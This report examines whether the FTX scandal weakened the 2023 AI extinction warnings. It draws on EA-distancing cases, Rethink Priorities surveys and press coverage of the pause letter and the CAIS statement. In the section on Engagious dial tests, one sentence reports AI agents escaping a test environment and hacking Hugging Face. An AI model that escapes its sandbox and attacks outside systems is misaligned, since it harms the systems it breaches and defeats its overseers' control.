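Most members who changed their behaviour stopped using the name "EA" but kept promoting the movement's ideas or projects. In the follow-up survey, 31% said they had done this, while 15% had stopped promoting EA for a time and only 6% had stopped for good. A person could therefore continue the same work on AI risk and describe it without mentioning the movement.

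Daniel Colson is the clearest example from 2023 of someone in AI policy trying to distance himself from effective altruism (EA). He launched the AI Policy Institute that August, after both warnings, to find political ways to avoid catastrophe from advanced AI. By October the institute had met two dozen lawmakers, and news outlets were using its polling. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported for the news site Semafor that Colson had "recently tried to distance himself from EA". Citing a 2016 speaker biography, she also reported that he had once helped direct a project to start EA student groups at every college.

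Matsakis mentioned the controversy over Bankman-Fried in the same sentence as Colson's distancing, which suggests a connection, but she did not quote him on his motive. Colson may well have wanted to escape the scandal, and he had further reason to be careful because he had founded a cryptocurrency company. Someone lobbying both parties on AI would also have reasons to avoid the label of any movement, especially one that critics already described as a network of people who benefited from billionaires.

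The evidence for other motives is stronger in the case of Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS. He had encountered EA as a first-year student and gone through an 80,000 Hours programme, and his organisation had accepted money from both FTX and Open Philanthropy. He denied being an effective altruist when journalists asked. A critic on the EA Forum said he was trying to dissociate himself from the movement and accused the founders of the Future of Life Institute of doing the same. Judging by the replies to Hendrycks on the forum, he objected to the doctrines and culture of the AI-focused part of the movement around San Francisco. One member answered that a person could be an effective altruist without being a strict longtermist or believing that we owe nothing special to the people close to us.

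Hendrycks's published views fit this account. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post by a member of the movement, recommends an article in which he argues that utilitarian thinking at AI companies raises the risk of human extinction. Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, and some might accept AI systems replacing humans if those systems were happier. Hendrycks also told TIME that he considered competitive pressures "the largest risk factor". People can worry about competition between AI companies without caring about longtermism. So Hendrycks had real disagreements with EA, and he may also have found it convenient to be outside the movement after FTX. His denials don't show how much each reason mattered.

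### Did FTX influence who signed the extinction statement?

Fortune (2023) reported in July that worries about AI had peaked with the CAIS statement. Most of the statement's authority came from the scientists and heads of AI companies who signed it. If CAIS was worried about its own links to FTX, relying on these signatories looks like a defence, because readers would judge the warning by Geoffrey Hinton's reputation rather than CAIS's. Establishing that motive would require confirmation from an organiser or a planning document that mentioned FTX.

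The choice to rely on prominent signatories also makes sense without the FTX collapse. A one-sentence statement persuades mainly through who signed it, and company heads were especially useful because they were warning about their own products. The Future of Life Institute had collected famous scientists' signatures for an open letter on AI in 2015, before FTX existed.

The list also included the chief executive of Anthropic, which the FTX estate then partly owned. An organiser mainly concerned with keeping FTX out of the story had some reason to leave him off, though his absence would have looked odd when his main competitors were on the list. Whatever CAIS intended, the signatories may still have distanced the statement from FTX, because a journalist who opened the list would see professors and executives before anyone associated with Bankman-Fried.

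### Promoting the movement or the cause

In June 2023, members of the movement held a "Strategy Fortnight" of posts on the EA Forum about its direction. One post described how CEA's communications team was approaching its work. Another discussed whether to put more resources into particular fields than into EA itself. That choice affected AI safety, whose supporters could either recruit people into a broad movement and hope that some would choose AI, or recruit for AI safety directly.

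A group that recruits people directly to work on AI risk can attract more of them because it asks for less agreement. A machine learning researcher who worries about losing control of AI need not accept longtermism, earning to give or any view about bed nets. The group also doesn't have to answer for FTX. The fundraisers' impression that donors still gave to causes but hesitated to fund movement building was another reason to recruit directly.

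On the other hand, a broad movement encourages people to compare problems and to change fields when the evidence changes, which an AI safety organisation has little reason to do. Some members also saw a free-rider problem. If everyone with a good reputation drops the label, those who keep it face more guilt by association. Respected AI researchers who called themselves effective altruists would have made the label less damaging for everyone else, but each had a reason to avoid it.

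FTX made this choice more urgent but didn't create it. Interest in AI had grown so fast since the release of ChatGPT that the field could increasingly recruit for itself. The June summary offered the guess that people who disliked EA were more likely to object to its perceived ties to the technology industry, or to earning to give, than to FTX. It also relayed a report that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by the scandal and called this plausible, though one author suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared.

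A reader asked whether anyone planned to survey groups that would know about EA, such as machine learning researchers and technology workers in the San Francisco area. Someone replied that there were no known plans, although people had offered various hypotheses about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers. Groups that had to describe themselves in the months around the warnings were therefore mostly guessing how much the EA label would hurt them.

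In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism ruled out shutting down, breaking up or renaming itself, and committed to looking after the EA community on the basis of its principles. The AI risk groups were not bound by this decision, and several had never used the effective altruism name.

### Anthropic

The best-known later case involves Anthropic. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that she was "not the expert" on effective altruism and didn't identify with the terminology, which she thought was somewhat outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation.

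Readers who knew the people involved found this hard to take seriously. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had quietly hired him in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy, and described him as closely associated with EA. Askell had been married to MacAskill. Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, had given money to GiveWell since their twenties, and all seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In a later interview, Amodei compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology without belonging to the party. This answer fits the facts better, and some members thought she gave it because her first answer had been ridiculed.

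Bankman-Fried's investment is an obvious reason for Anthropic's caution about being associated with effective altruism, but there are others. Many effective altruists doubted that anyone should be building highly capable AI, which was Anthropic's business. A company that deals with governments and large customers also has reasons to avoid any ideological label. By 2025 the movement's reputation had suffered further, partly because many people blamed EA for the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. One member said she had begun to call herself "EA adjacent" before it was fashionable, after a dispute that had nothing to do with FTX. An Anthropic employee who did identify as an effective altruist wrote that the company was far closer to EA than almost any other large company and should be less evasive about this.

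### What distancing reveals about the cost of FTX

Groups that avoided the effective altruism (EA) label presumably expected it to harm them, but they may have been mistaken. Effective altruists had spent months reading and arguing about FTX, while surveys found that few people outside the movement had heard of EA. One member argued that leaders who played down their connections to EA were still reacting to the shock of the collapse and greatly overestimated how much others held the movement responsible.

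When groups distance themselves from EA, it also becomes harder to measure how much FTX damaged trust in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning of a group's connection to FTX through EA lowers a person's trust in it by 20 points out of 100. If 30% of the audience knows about the connection, average trust falls by 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. If the group drops the label and only 5% find out, the average falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. A researcher who measured only that one-point drop might wrongly conclude that people hardly cared about FTX, because a mild association that everyone knew about would produce the same result if it lowered each person's trust by one point. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to ask people whether they knew of the connection, or tell a random subset about it and compare their answers with the rest.

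Not mentioning a connection to effective altruism can itself damage trust if someone discovers it. Matsakis found Colson's connection through one old speaker biography. Readers of her article learned at the same time that he had been active in the movement and that he was now playing it down, so either could explain any loss of trust. The Amodei interview had a similar effect on people who already knew about her family. The harm from a failed attempt at distancing therefore doesn't show how much harm the FTX connection would have done if the group had simply acknowledged it.

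## Did the public connect the extinction warnings with FTX?

Probably very few people connected the two, because very few had heard of effective altruism (EA). About one American adult in five recognised Bankman-Fried's name in 2024 and 2025, but only 1–2% could describe EA well enough to suggest that they knew of it. No pollster seems to have asked people whether they linked FTX with the warnings about AI, so the evidence comes from surveys about EA, polls about the extinction statement and experiments on how to talk about AI risk.

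Rethink Priorities ran most of these surveys. It does much of its work for EA organisations and donors, who would have been glad to learn that the scandal had done little harm. But it publishes its methods and has disputed at least one poll whose results favoured the movement.

### Students

Rethink Priorities surveyed university students from November 2022, the month of the FTX bankruptcy, to February 2023. It asked what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. Most had never encountered it. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) referred to FTX or Bankman-Fried, directly or indirectly. With a group that small, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

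The June 2023 post *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* first reported that 18 respondents, 1.1% of the total, brought up FTX when asked about EA. A reader objected that 18 out of 233 was 7.7%, which did not seem so small. One of the authors then realised that 18 covered the whole sample, including five people who had not encountered EA. The author changed 18 to 13 but left the 1.1%, which was calculated from 18. It is odd that those five brought up FTX when asked about a movement they had supposedly never come across. Perhaps they knew the phrase only from news about the fraud.

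The same reader's more serious objection to the questions was that someone asked what effective altruism means can give a textbook definition and still think less of the movement because of FTX. The reader suggested asking people whether they had any concerns or negative opinions about EA, and expected Bankman-Fried's trial to make more people aware of the connection.

The Centre for Effective Altruism also polled organisers of university groups in May 2023. Their average worry about how students saw their group was 3.8 out of 10. Two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn. Organisers mostly meet students who are still willing to come to an EA event, so they could easily have missed the ones the scandal had put off.

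### The general public

Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults about EA before the collapse and again in February and March 2023, just before the pause letter. About 99% of those who were aware of EA did not mention FTX. Attitudes to EA were still positive and may have improved. But people who also knew about FTX had a much lower opinion of EA (d = −1.5).

The statistic d expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual answers are spread:

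d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Here group 1 knew about both EA and FTX, and group 2 knew only about EA. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of −1.5 means that the average member of group 1 rated EA lower than about 93% of group 2 did. That is a very large gap, but the estimate was very uncertain, presumably because so few respondents knew about both.

Later surveys found a gap in the same direction. The second wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities' large survey of American adults, covered about 5,600 people between February and April 2025. Among those who clearly knew what EA was, people who had heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average and those who had not rated it 5.6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The true gap was probably smaller than the 2023 estimate of d = −1.5. A 1.2-point gap would match that estimate only if the standard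 deviation were 0.8, which is implausibly narrow when at least a fifth of these people viewed EA negatively and about two-thirds viewed it positively.

Neither survey followed the same people over time, so neither shows that learning about FTX lowered anyone's opinion of EA. Some respondents had probably heard of EA only because of the fraud and had no earlier, better opinion of it. Others may already have disliked the movement. *Pulse*, Rethink Priorities' report on the first wave, suggests that such critics may have appreciated having a concrete example to point to.

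That first wave covered 4,890 adults between July and September 2024. Nine of them alluded to FTX when explaining what EA was. All nine viewed EA negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone who did. The survey estimated that only 1–2% of adults really knew about EA, which would be 50 to 100 respondents, so roughly one in ten or more of those who knew about EA thought of FTX. (The percentages are weighted, so these head counts are approximate.) Among the roughly 590 people who claimed to have heard of EA, the share was 1.5%. The 99% reported in 2023 may therefore have depended on a broad definition of awareness.

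Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, written by a critic of the movement, says public perception of EA declined because of Bankman-Fried. The surveys support this for the small group who knew about both, but they show no fall in average opinion among everyone who knew about EA.

The member who compiled the movement's activity figures found that Google searches for "effective altruism" jumped when FTX failed and then fell quickly. From March 2023, the month of the pause letter, searches were back to about their level in the first half of 2022. But the most common related searches had become more negative. One of the top 19 was clearly negative in early 2022, compared with eight of 19 between June and September 2023. About half of those eight concerned FTX.

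### How many people had heard of effective altruism?

In autumn 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of 1,000 Americans were familiar with effective altruism, and that 81% of those people approved of it. In November, Rethink Priorities argued in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* that the 22% figure was almost certainly wrong.

People often claim to know a term because they recognise the words in it or don't want to seem ignorant. To measure this, the researchers invented a term, "Globally neutral advocacy", and more than 12% of respondents said they had heard of it. Their own October 2023 survey found that 16% of adults would claim to have heard of EA. After reading people's explanations of EA, the researchers put genuine awareness at 3%, or about 1% by a stricter standard. To meet that standard, people had to say something specific, such as that EA means using evidence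 to do as much good as possible with donations or a career, or name a person or scandal connected with the movement.

The researchers had used similar checks before FTX failed. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* explains that they hid the term among 19 unrelated ones so that respondents could not guess the survey's subject.

| Survey of US adults | Respondents | Claimed to have heard of EA | Passed the strictest check |
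| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 1,300, split between two question formats | 16% | About 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | Under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | About 1% or less |

The fall from 2.6% to about 1% may not be real, because Rethink Priorities had tightened its checks over time, including those for people who looked up the answer. A small change is also hard to detect when so few people know the term. The scandal clearly did not make EA widely known, even though the October survey took place around the start of Bankman-Fried's trial and the later ones came after his conviction and the OpenAI board dispute, which had brought EA more publicity.

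FTX itself was far better known. The share of adults who claimed to have heard of it fell from about 19% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, and the share who claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried fell from about 22% to 20%. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published 2026 Pulse results.

These figures describe the whole population, but awareness was higher among richer and more educated people, men, those aged 25 to 45 and people who had attended certain elite universities. AI companies, newspapers and government offices recruit from roughly these groups. Although the scandal hardly registered with the public, it could therefore have mattered more to the people the warnings were meant to persuade.

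### How large could the effect have been?

A rough calculation shows how little the average opinion could have moved. It starts with the students. If the 18 who mentioned FTX were 1.1% of the sample, the sample had about 18 / 0.011 ≈ 1,640 people. The 13 who had also encountered EA were then about 13 / 1,640 ≈ 0.8% of it. Suppose that each of them thought worse of EA by 1.5 standard deviations, the gap found among the general public, and that nobody else changed their mind. The average would fall by

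0.008 × 1.5 = 0.012 standard deviations.

A poll of 2,400 people has a margin of error larger than that, so pollsters would almost certainly have missed it.

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it applies a gap measured among American adults to a share measured among students and treats that gap as a change caused by FTX. It also counts only people who brought up FTX unprompted, which leaves out those who knew about the connection but did not mention it.

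A worst-case estimate can allow for this undercount. If 2% of adults really knew of EA, and all of them knew about FTX and lowered their opinion by the full 1.5 standard deviations, the average would still fall by only 0.03 standard deviations. Because so few people had heard of EA, any harm that depended on people recognizing the movement's name was limited.

But people did not need to know about EA to connect FTX with AI. Someone could have read that Bankman-Fried had put $500 million into Anthropic, or had given money to CAIS, without noticing the words "effective altruism". About 20% of adults had heard of him. If all of them had made the connection and reacted as strongly, the average would have fallen by 0.30 standard deviations, which a poll would easily detect. The true share was surely much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

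Even a reliable figure would measure opinions of EA, not of AI risk. Someone can think effective altruists are dishonest or foolish and still worry about AI, especially if the warning comes from Geoffrey Hinton.

### Did people agree with the extinction statement?

Rethink Priorities polled American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, starting three days after CAIS published its statement. It recruited 2,503 people online, kept the 2,407 who completed the survey and passed attention checks, and adjusted the answers to represent the adult population. Respondents read the full statement. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When asked whether they supported or opposed it, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

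Despite this agreement, most people thought extinction unlikely. The median respondent gave AI a 15% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but the most common answer was around 1%, and about 13% of adults would have said zero. Most people also worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

A poll by the AI Policy Institute, Daniel Colson's advocacy group, found more agreement. The group reported at its launch that 70% of voters thought reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The AI Policy Institute had an interest in a high number, but even in the poll with the lower figure, a majority accepted the central claim of a group that FTX had funded.

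The 59% majority could still reflect some loss of support because of FTX, since the figure might have been 61% without the scandal. No earlier poll had tested the same sentence, because CAIS had only just written it. Most respondents were probably reacting to the sentence and had never heard of CAIS, let alone its donors. The press reported the FTX estate's demand for CAIS's records only in October.

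In a second survey, of 1,101 Americans, Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed to explain why. Two researchers sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an answer could count towards more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
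| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

No theme concerned FTX, effective altruism or the people who had signed the statement. The smallest theme came from only two respondents, so probably no more than one or two people mentioned FTX, if any. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the public held FTX against the warnings, and it suggests that they did not.

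Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people don't always know why they hold an opinion and may think of their reasons afterwards. Someone who distrusted wealthy technologists after FTX might feel that the statement was overblown and write that climate change mattered more. An open answer of a sentence or two would not reveal the influence of FTX.

The public had reasons unrelated to FTX to distrust some of the people issuing the warnings. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and several such executives had signed the statement. The names of AI scientists also gave the statement authority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found no significant improvement in public opinion of AI scientists between 2024 and 2025, and linked negative opinions partly to fear of unintended consequences. Its comparison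 starts too late to show whether trust fell when FTX collapsed.

### Experiments on messages and messengers

No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether people respond differently to a warning about AI extinction when they are told that FTX funded the group behind it, or when the warning is attributed to effective altruists rather than other people.

Most experiments on AI warnings since 2023 have varied the message rather than who delivers it. The Seismic Foundation, working with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested several themes on 1,063 people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. This makes it harder to blame FTX for public indifference, since extinction warnings appear to be less persuasive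 than other warnings about AI, whoever gives them.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, based on a master's dissertation at Oxford, varied the emotional tone of messages shown to 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how serious people thought the risk was, while support for regulation depended more on whether they believed it would work. A scandal that undermined a messenger's credibility could therefore plausibly weaken the warning, although the experiment concerned the credibility of the message rather than trust in the organisation behind it.

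The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, came closer to studying messengers. *AI X-risk in the news* measured people's concern on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after they saw a news article or video, and examined how the effect related to trust in the outlet. But trust in a newspaper is different from trust in the scientists or campaigners it quotes. Since December 2022, the Observatory has also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and counted how many mention AI, but this doesn't show who warned them about it.

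The most relevant recent work on messengers is from Engagious, an American research firm. In the summer of 2026, it played scripts about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a real incident that July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants found the danger much more plausible.

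The comparison suggests that company heads' fame did not make their warnings persuasive to everyone. The evidence is weak because Engagious used small groups, did not assign the scripts at random and changed other parts of the script between rounds. The firm doesn't report mentioning EA or FTX to anyone, although FTX had been a large shareholder in Amodei's company.

Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* found that people generally liked specific causes such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness better than broad concepts such as effective altruism, and that longtermism was consistently the least popular term. AI risk groups that dropped the EA label were therefore probably right that it did not help them with the public. But this doesn't show that FTX had damaged the label, since people might prefer "AI safety" just because it is easier to understand.

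A proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Experiments to test EA / longtermist framings and branding*, included a study comparing how people respond to effective altruism when it mainly represents AI risk and when it represents a wider range of causes. The study would measure how the focus on AI affects EA's reputation, but answering the FTX question requires measuring how the link with EA affects warnings about AI.

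Research on who should deliver AI safety messages is also lacking on questions unrelated to FTX. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 post by a communications specialist who had worked on climate change, found no organisation that researched both messages and messengers for AI safety and then trained people the public already trusted, such as doctors or religious leaders, to deliver the messages. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, argued in a funding proposal that even an incomplete study of AI advocacy would provide more evidence than the field had.

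Experiments that vary the messenger are not difficult to run. In 2025, researchers studying AI's environmental impact randomly told some Americans that the information came from a scientist and others that it came from a journalist. When a reader of Rethink Priorities' 2023 study suggested that the people warning about AI were too similar to one another, the study's author, David Moss, replied that an experiment with different messengers would be "relatively straightforward" to run.

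## How often did journalists bring FTX into stories about the warnings?

Judging by a small sample, journalists did not often bring FTX into stories about the warnings. Of ten articles from 2023 about the warnings or the groups behind them, three mention FTX or Bankman-Fried, and none of those three is a first-day news report. Reporters who asked who had paid for the pause letter mostly wrote about Elon Musk.

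Journalists could easily have mentioned FTX, because Fortune, the New York Times and TIME had all published articles on Bankman-Fried and his causes before the letter came out. The Fortune and New York Times articles were about AI.

### Coverage before the pause letter

In Fortune's AI newsletter on 15 November 2022, four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn predicted that if EA fell into disrepute, AI safety research "may well suffer with it". He wrote that there could be much less money for the subject, and that disillusionment with the movement could put talented students off entering the field. He added that many people in AI ethics would be happy with that outcome.

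Kahn was forecasting what would happen to research, and neither of his reasons depends on what newspaper readers think of an open letter. Funding held up better than he feared, at least for CAIS and ARC, because Open Philanthropy stepped in. The effect on students is harder to judge, because the release of ChatGPT two weeks after his article brought so many new people to the subject that they would obscure the loss of those FTX had put off. His forecast also assumed that people would keep coming to AI safety through EA, which was less true by mid-2023.

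The following month, The New York Times published *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I*, the source of the $530 million figure. According to its summary, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent that sum "to battle what they saw as the dangers of artificial intelligence". Most of the money had bought shares in Anthropic, so this wording made a venture investment sound like a campaign. Readers who remembered only the summary would have thought of FTX as a leading backer of warnings about AI, months before the best-known warnings were published.

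An article more damaging to the movement's leaders came out on 15 March 2023, a week before the date on the pause letter and two weeks before most of the press covered the letter. In TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, Charlotte Alter reported that colleagues had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried as early as 2018. That April, four executives at Alameda Research wrote a document accusing him of gross negligence, then met him and offered him a buyout if he resigned. He refused, and the four left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

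According to Alter's sources, Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others also took their concerns to MacAskill, to Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. One person wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". In 2022 MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, and organisations connected to MacAskill received about $33 million from the Future Fund.

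After the bankruptcy, the movement's leaders had said that Bankman-Fried deceived them. Alter's article raised the worse possibility that they had ignored people who had recognized his dishonesty. The people who complained in 2018 had described dishonesty, careless accounting and relationships with subordinates, but none claimed to have reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on that scale, and prosecutors alleged that the fraud began in 2019. Many of her sources were anonymous. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an independent investigation. The article convinced at least one well-informed member of the movement, who had thought Alter's earlier reporting on EA misleading but found no major misrepresentations in this one (*Time article discussion*).

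Alter did not discuss AI, but two of the people she named connect her story to the warnings. Karnofsky's organisation had just become the main funder of CAIS. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had lent Alameda cryptocurrency worth $110 million in its early days, a figure Alter took from Semafor. A reporter could have used Alter's two-week-old article to link the pause letter with Bankman-Fried, but the link would have been weak, since the loan predated FTX and Alter did not accuse Tallinn of anything.

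The story seems to have spread as cryptocurrency news. On 17 March, CoinDesk (2023) discussed it on a video programme alongside a finding by FTX's new managers that $2.2 billion had gone to Bankman-Fried.

### How the articles were chosen

The articles come from web searches for coverage of the pause letter, the extinction statement and the influence of AI risk groups in Washington. These searches favour articles that are free to read, and some articles, such as Matsakis's in Semafor, surfaced because they mention Bankman-Fried. The sample is therefore only illustrative, and it probably overstates how often FTX came up.

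It also covers a tiny part of what the press wrote. In the EA Forum post *FLI open letter*, a supporter of the pause letter listed the New York Times, the BBC, the Washington Post, NBC, ABC, CNN, CBS and TIME among the outlets that had covered it. Only the New York Times is among the ten. Five further articles, from the Associated Press, CNN, the German broadcaster DW, the insurance trade site Carrier Management and the Los Angeles Times, are not part of the count but help show which donors and motives reporters had in mind.

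### The pause letter

Kahn is the most useful case because he had made the connection himself four months earlier. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, published on 29 March, Kahn (2023) named Tallinn as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He also quoted a spokesperson for Anthropic, whose funding round Bankman-Fried had led, and listed a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple among the signatories. Any of these details could have led him to FTX, but he mentioned neither FTX nor EA. He may have thought the connection irrelevant to a story about who had signed and what they wanted, or he may have had no room for it.

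He added criticism to the article that day, and it did not mention FTX either. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI company, objected that a government moratorium would be "awful innovation policy". The linguist Emily Bender and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter fed the hype about AI and distracted from harms that were already happening.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023) described some of the people who had long worried about AI as part of an online community of "rationalists or effective altruists" who believed that AI could destroy humanity. It did not mention any donor, although the newspaper had published its report on FTX's AI money less than four months before.

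Many readers would have met the story through a news agency. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) also ran on other sites, including that of KSL, a broadcaster in Utah. It reported that the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, was funded mainly by the Musk Foundation, and also by Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. This information came from the European Union's transparency register, where organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their funding. The article described Founders Pledge as a London-based effective altruism group but did not mention Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor.

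Other reporters also linked the institute's funding to Musk. Kelly (2023) called the institute "a nonprofit backed by Musk" in the CNN article *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause*. DW wrote that Musk was its primary funder, and Carrier Management (2023) identified his foundation as the biggest contributor. He was also the most famous signatory, had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it, and ran a company developing self-driving cars, which gave sceptical reporters plenty to write about. In the Associated Press article *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT*, O'Brien (2023) quoted a law professor who called Musk's signature "deeply hypocritical" because Tesla had resisted accountability for its own AI.

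The institute therefore had to defend its ties to Musk. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, published on 31 March, its president, Max Tegmark, laughed off the suggestion that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. The article first called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor, which Reuters later corrected to a major donor. Four researchers whose work the letter had cited, including Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, complained to Reuters or on Twitter. Mitchell argued that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Her criticism concerned motives and money, but the article did not mention FTX.

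The articles that mentioned Bankman-Fried commented on the letter rather than announcing it. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, published within days of the letter, described longtermism as "a kind of secular religion" popular with the technology elite because it encouraged people to seek wealth and spend it on far-future problems. It named "disgraced FTX CEO Sam Bankman-Fried" as a recent adherent, then reported that Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015.

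The mention shows readers what kind of people hold the view, and the word "disgraced" makes it unflattering. But Vice did not claim that Bankman-Fried had paid for the letter, or explain what his fraud implied about AI. Later, the article relayed a criticism that longtermism can excuse morally dubious actions. A reader could combine this with the sentence about Bankman-Fried and conclude that people who fear AI might also bend the rules, but the article did not draw that conclusion itself.

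PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* treated Bankman-Fried as the reason readers might know the word "longtermism". It introduced him as the leader of the collapsed exchange, which it misspelled "FTC", and as an outspoken advocate of effective altruism for future people. It then mocked worrying about space colonies several thousand years from now instead of climate change and food. The joke is about the movement's judgement and has little to do with the fraud. The writer seems to have overestimated how many readers had met these ideas through FTX, since few people could describe EA in surveys.

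Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* makes longtermism its main complaint but never mentions FTX. It names Musk and Peter Thiel as champions of longtermism, and mentions effective altruism as an overlapping view. It quotes Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian, who argues that longtermists had talked up powerful AI as a saviour, that billionaires "bought into this", and that the same people were now frightened by the speed of progress.

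### The extinction statement

CAIS had received far more direct support from FTX than the Future of Life Institute is known to have received, so its warning gave reporters a better opportunity to mention FTX. But Roose (2023) described CAIS only as a nonprofit organisation in the New York Times report of 30 May, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. He named no funders and did not mention EA or FTX.

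Roose's story was about executives calling their own products dangerous. Dan Hendrycks told him that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had so far voiced their fears only in private. Hendrycks said CAIS had kept it to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. CAIS had first shown it to a few prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it had reached the AI companies from there. The signatories were so well known that the small organisation that had collected their names received little attention. Finding its donors would also have taken some work, since the FTX estate did not ask a court for CAIS's records until October.

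In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, a Fortune newsletter, Meyer (2023) compared the statement to the March letter, which he identified by Musk and Wozniak's signatures. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy. That suspicion concerned the AI companies' commercial interests. It was a natural question because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement, though their signatures were meant to give the warning weight.

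Readers could still connect the warnings to FTX themselves. *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism*, a blog post from 5 June 2023, quoted a passage about how OpenAI could profit from fear of AI. The passage reminded the blogger of longtermism, and the post then introduced MacAskill's movement and named Bankman-Fried as one of its big supporters. One blog post does not show how common this was, but it illustrates why counting mentions of FTX in newspapers cannot settle what their readers thought.

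### Reporting on influence

By the autumn, journalists were reporting on the groups themselves. Politico reported in October that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the investigation in the Fortune newsletter where Kahn had made FTX the main story eleven months before. She wrote about billionaires, OpenAI, Anthropic and the $69 million that five technology companies had spent on lobbying in 2022. She treated it as a story about the technology industry buying influence and did not mention EA or FTX.

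Matsakis did mention Bankman-Fried in her Semafor article on new think tanks that month, as background to Colson's attempt to distance himself from EA. The specialist press also reported the FTX estate's request for records from CAIS, which published the extinction statement. Those reports put FTX and CAIS in the same headline, but they are not in the count because they were prompted by a bankruptcy court filing and would have appeared even if no journalist had wondered whether FTX's money had any bearing on the warning.

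| Article | Date in 2023 | Funders named | EA or longtermism named | FTX or Bankman-Fried named | What the mention does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn, Fortune | 29 March | None | No | No | None |
| The New York Times | 29 March | None | EA | No | None |
| Reuters, first report | 29 March | Musk Foundation, Founders Pledge, Silicon Valley Community Foundation | EA | No | None |
| Reuters, on cited experts | 31 March | Musk Foundation | No | No | None |
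| Vice | Days after the letter | Musk | Longtermism | Yes | Identifies longtermism, unflatteringly |
| Popular Science | Days after the letter | None | Both | No | None |
| PC Gamer | Soon after the letter | Not checked | Both | Yes | Identifies longtermism and mocks its judgement |
| Roose, New York Times | 30 May | None | No | No | None |
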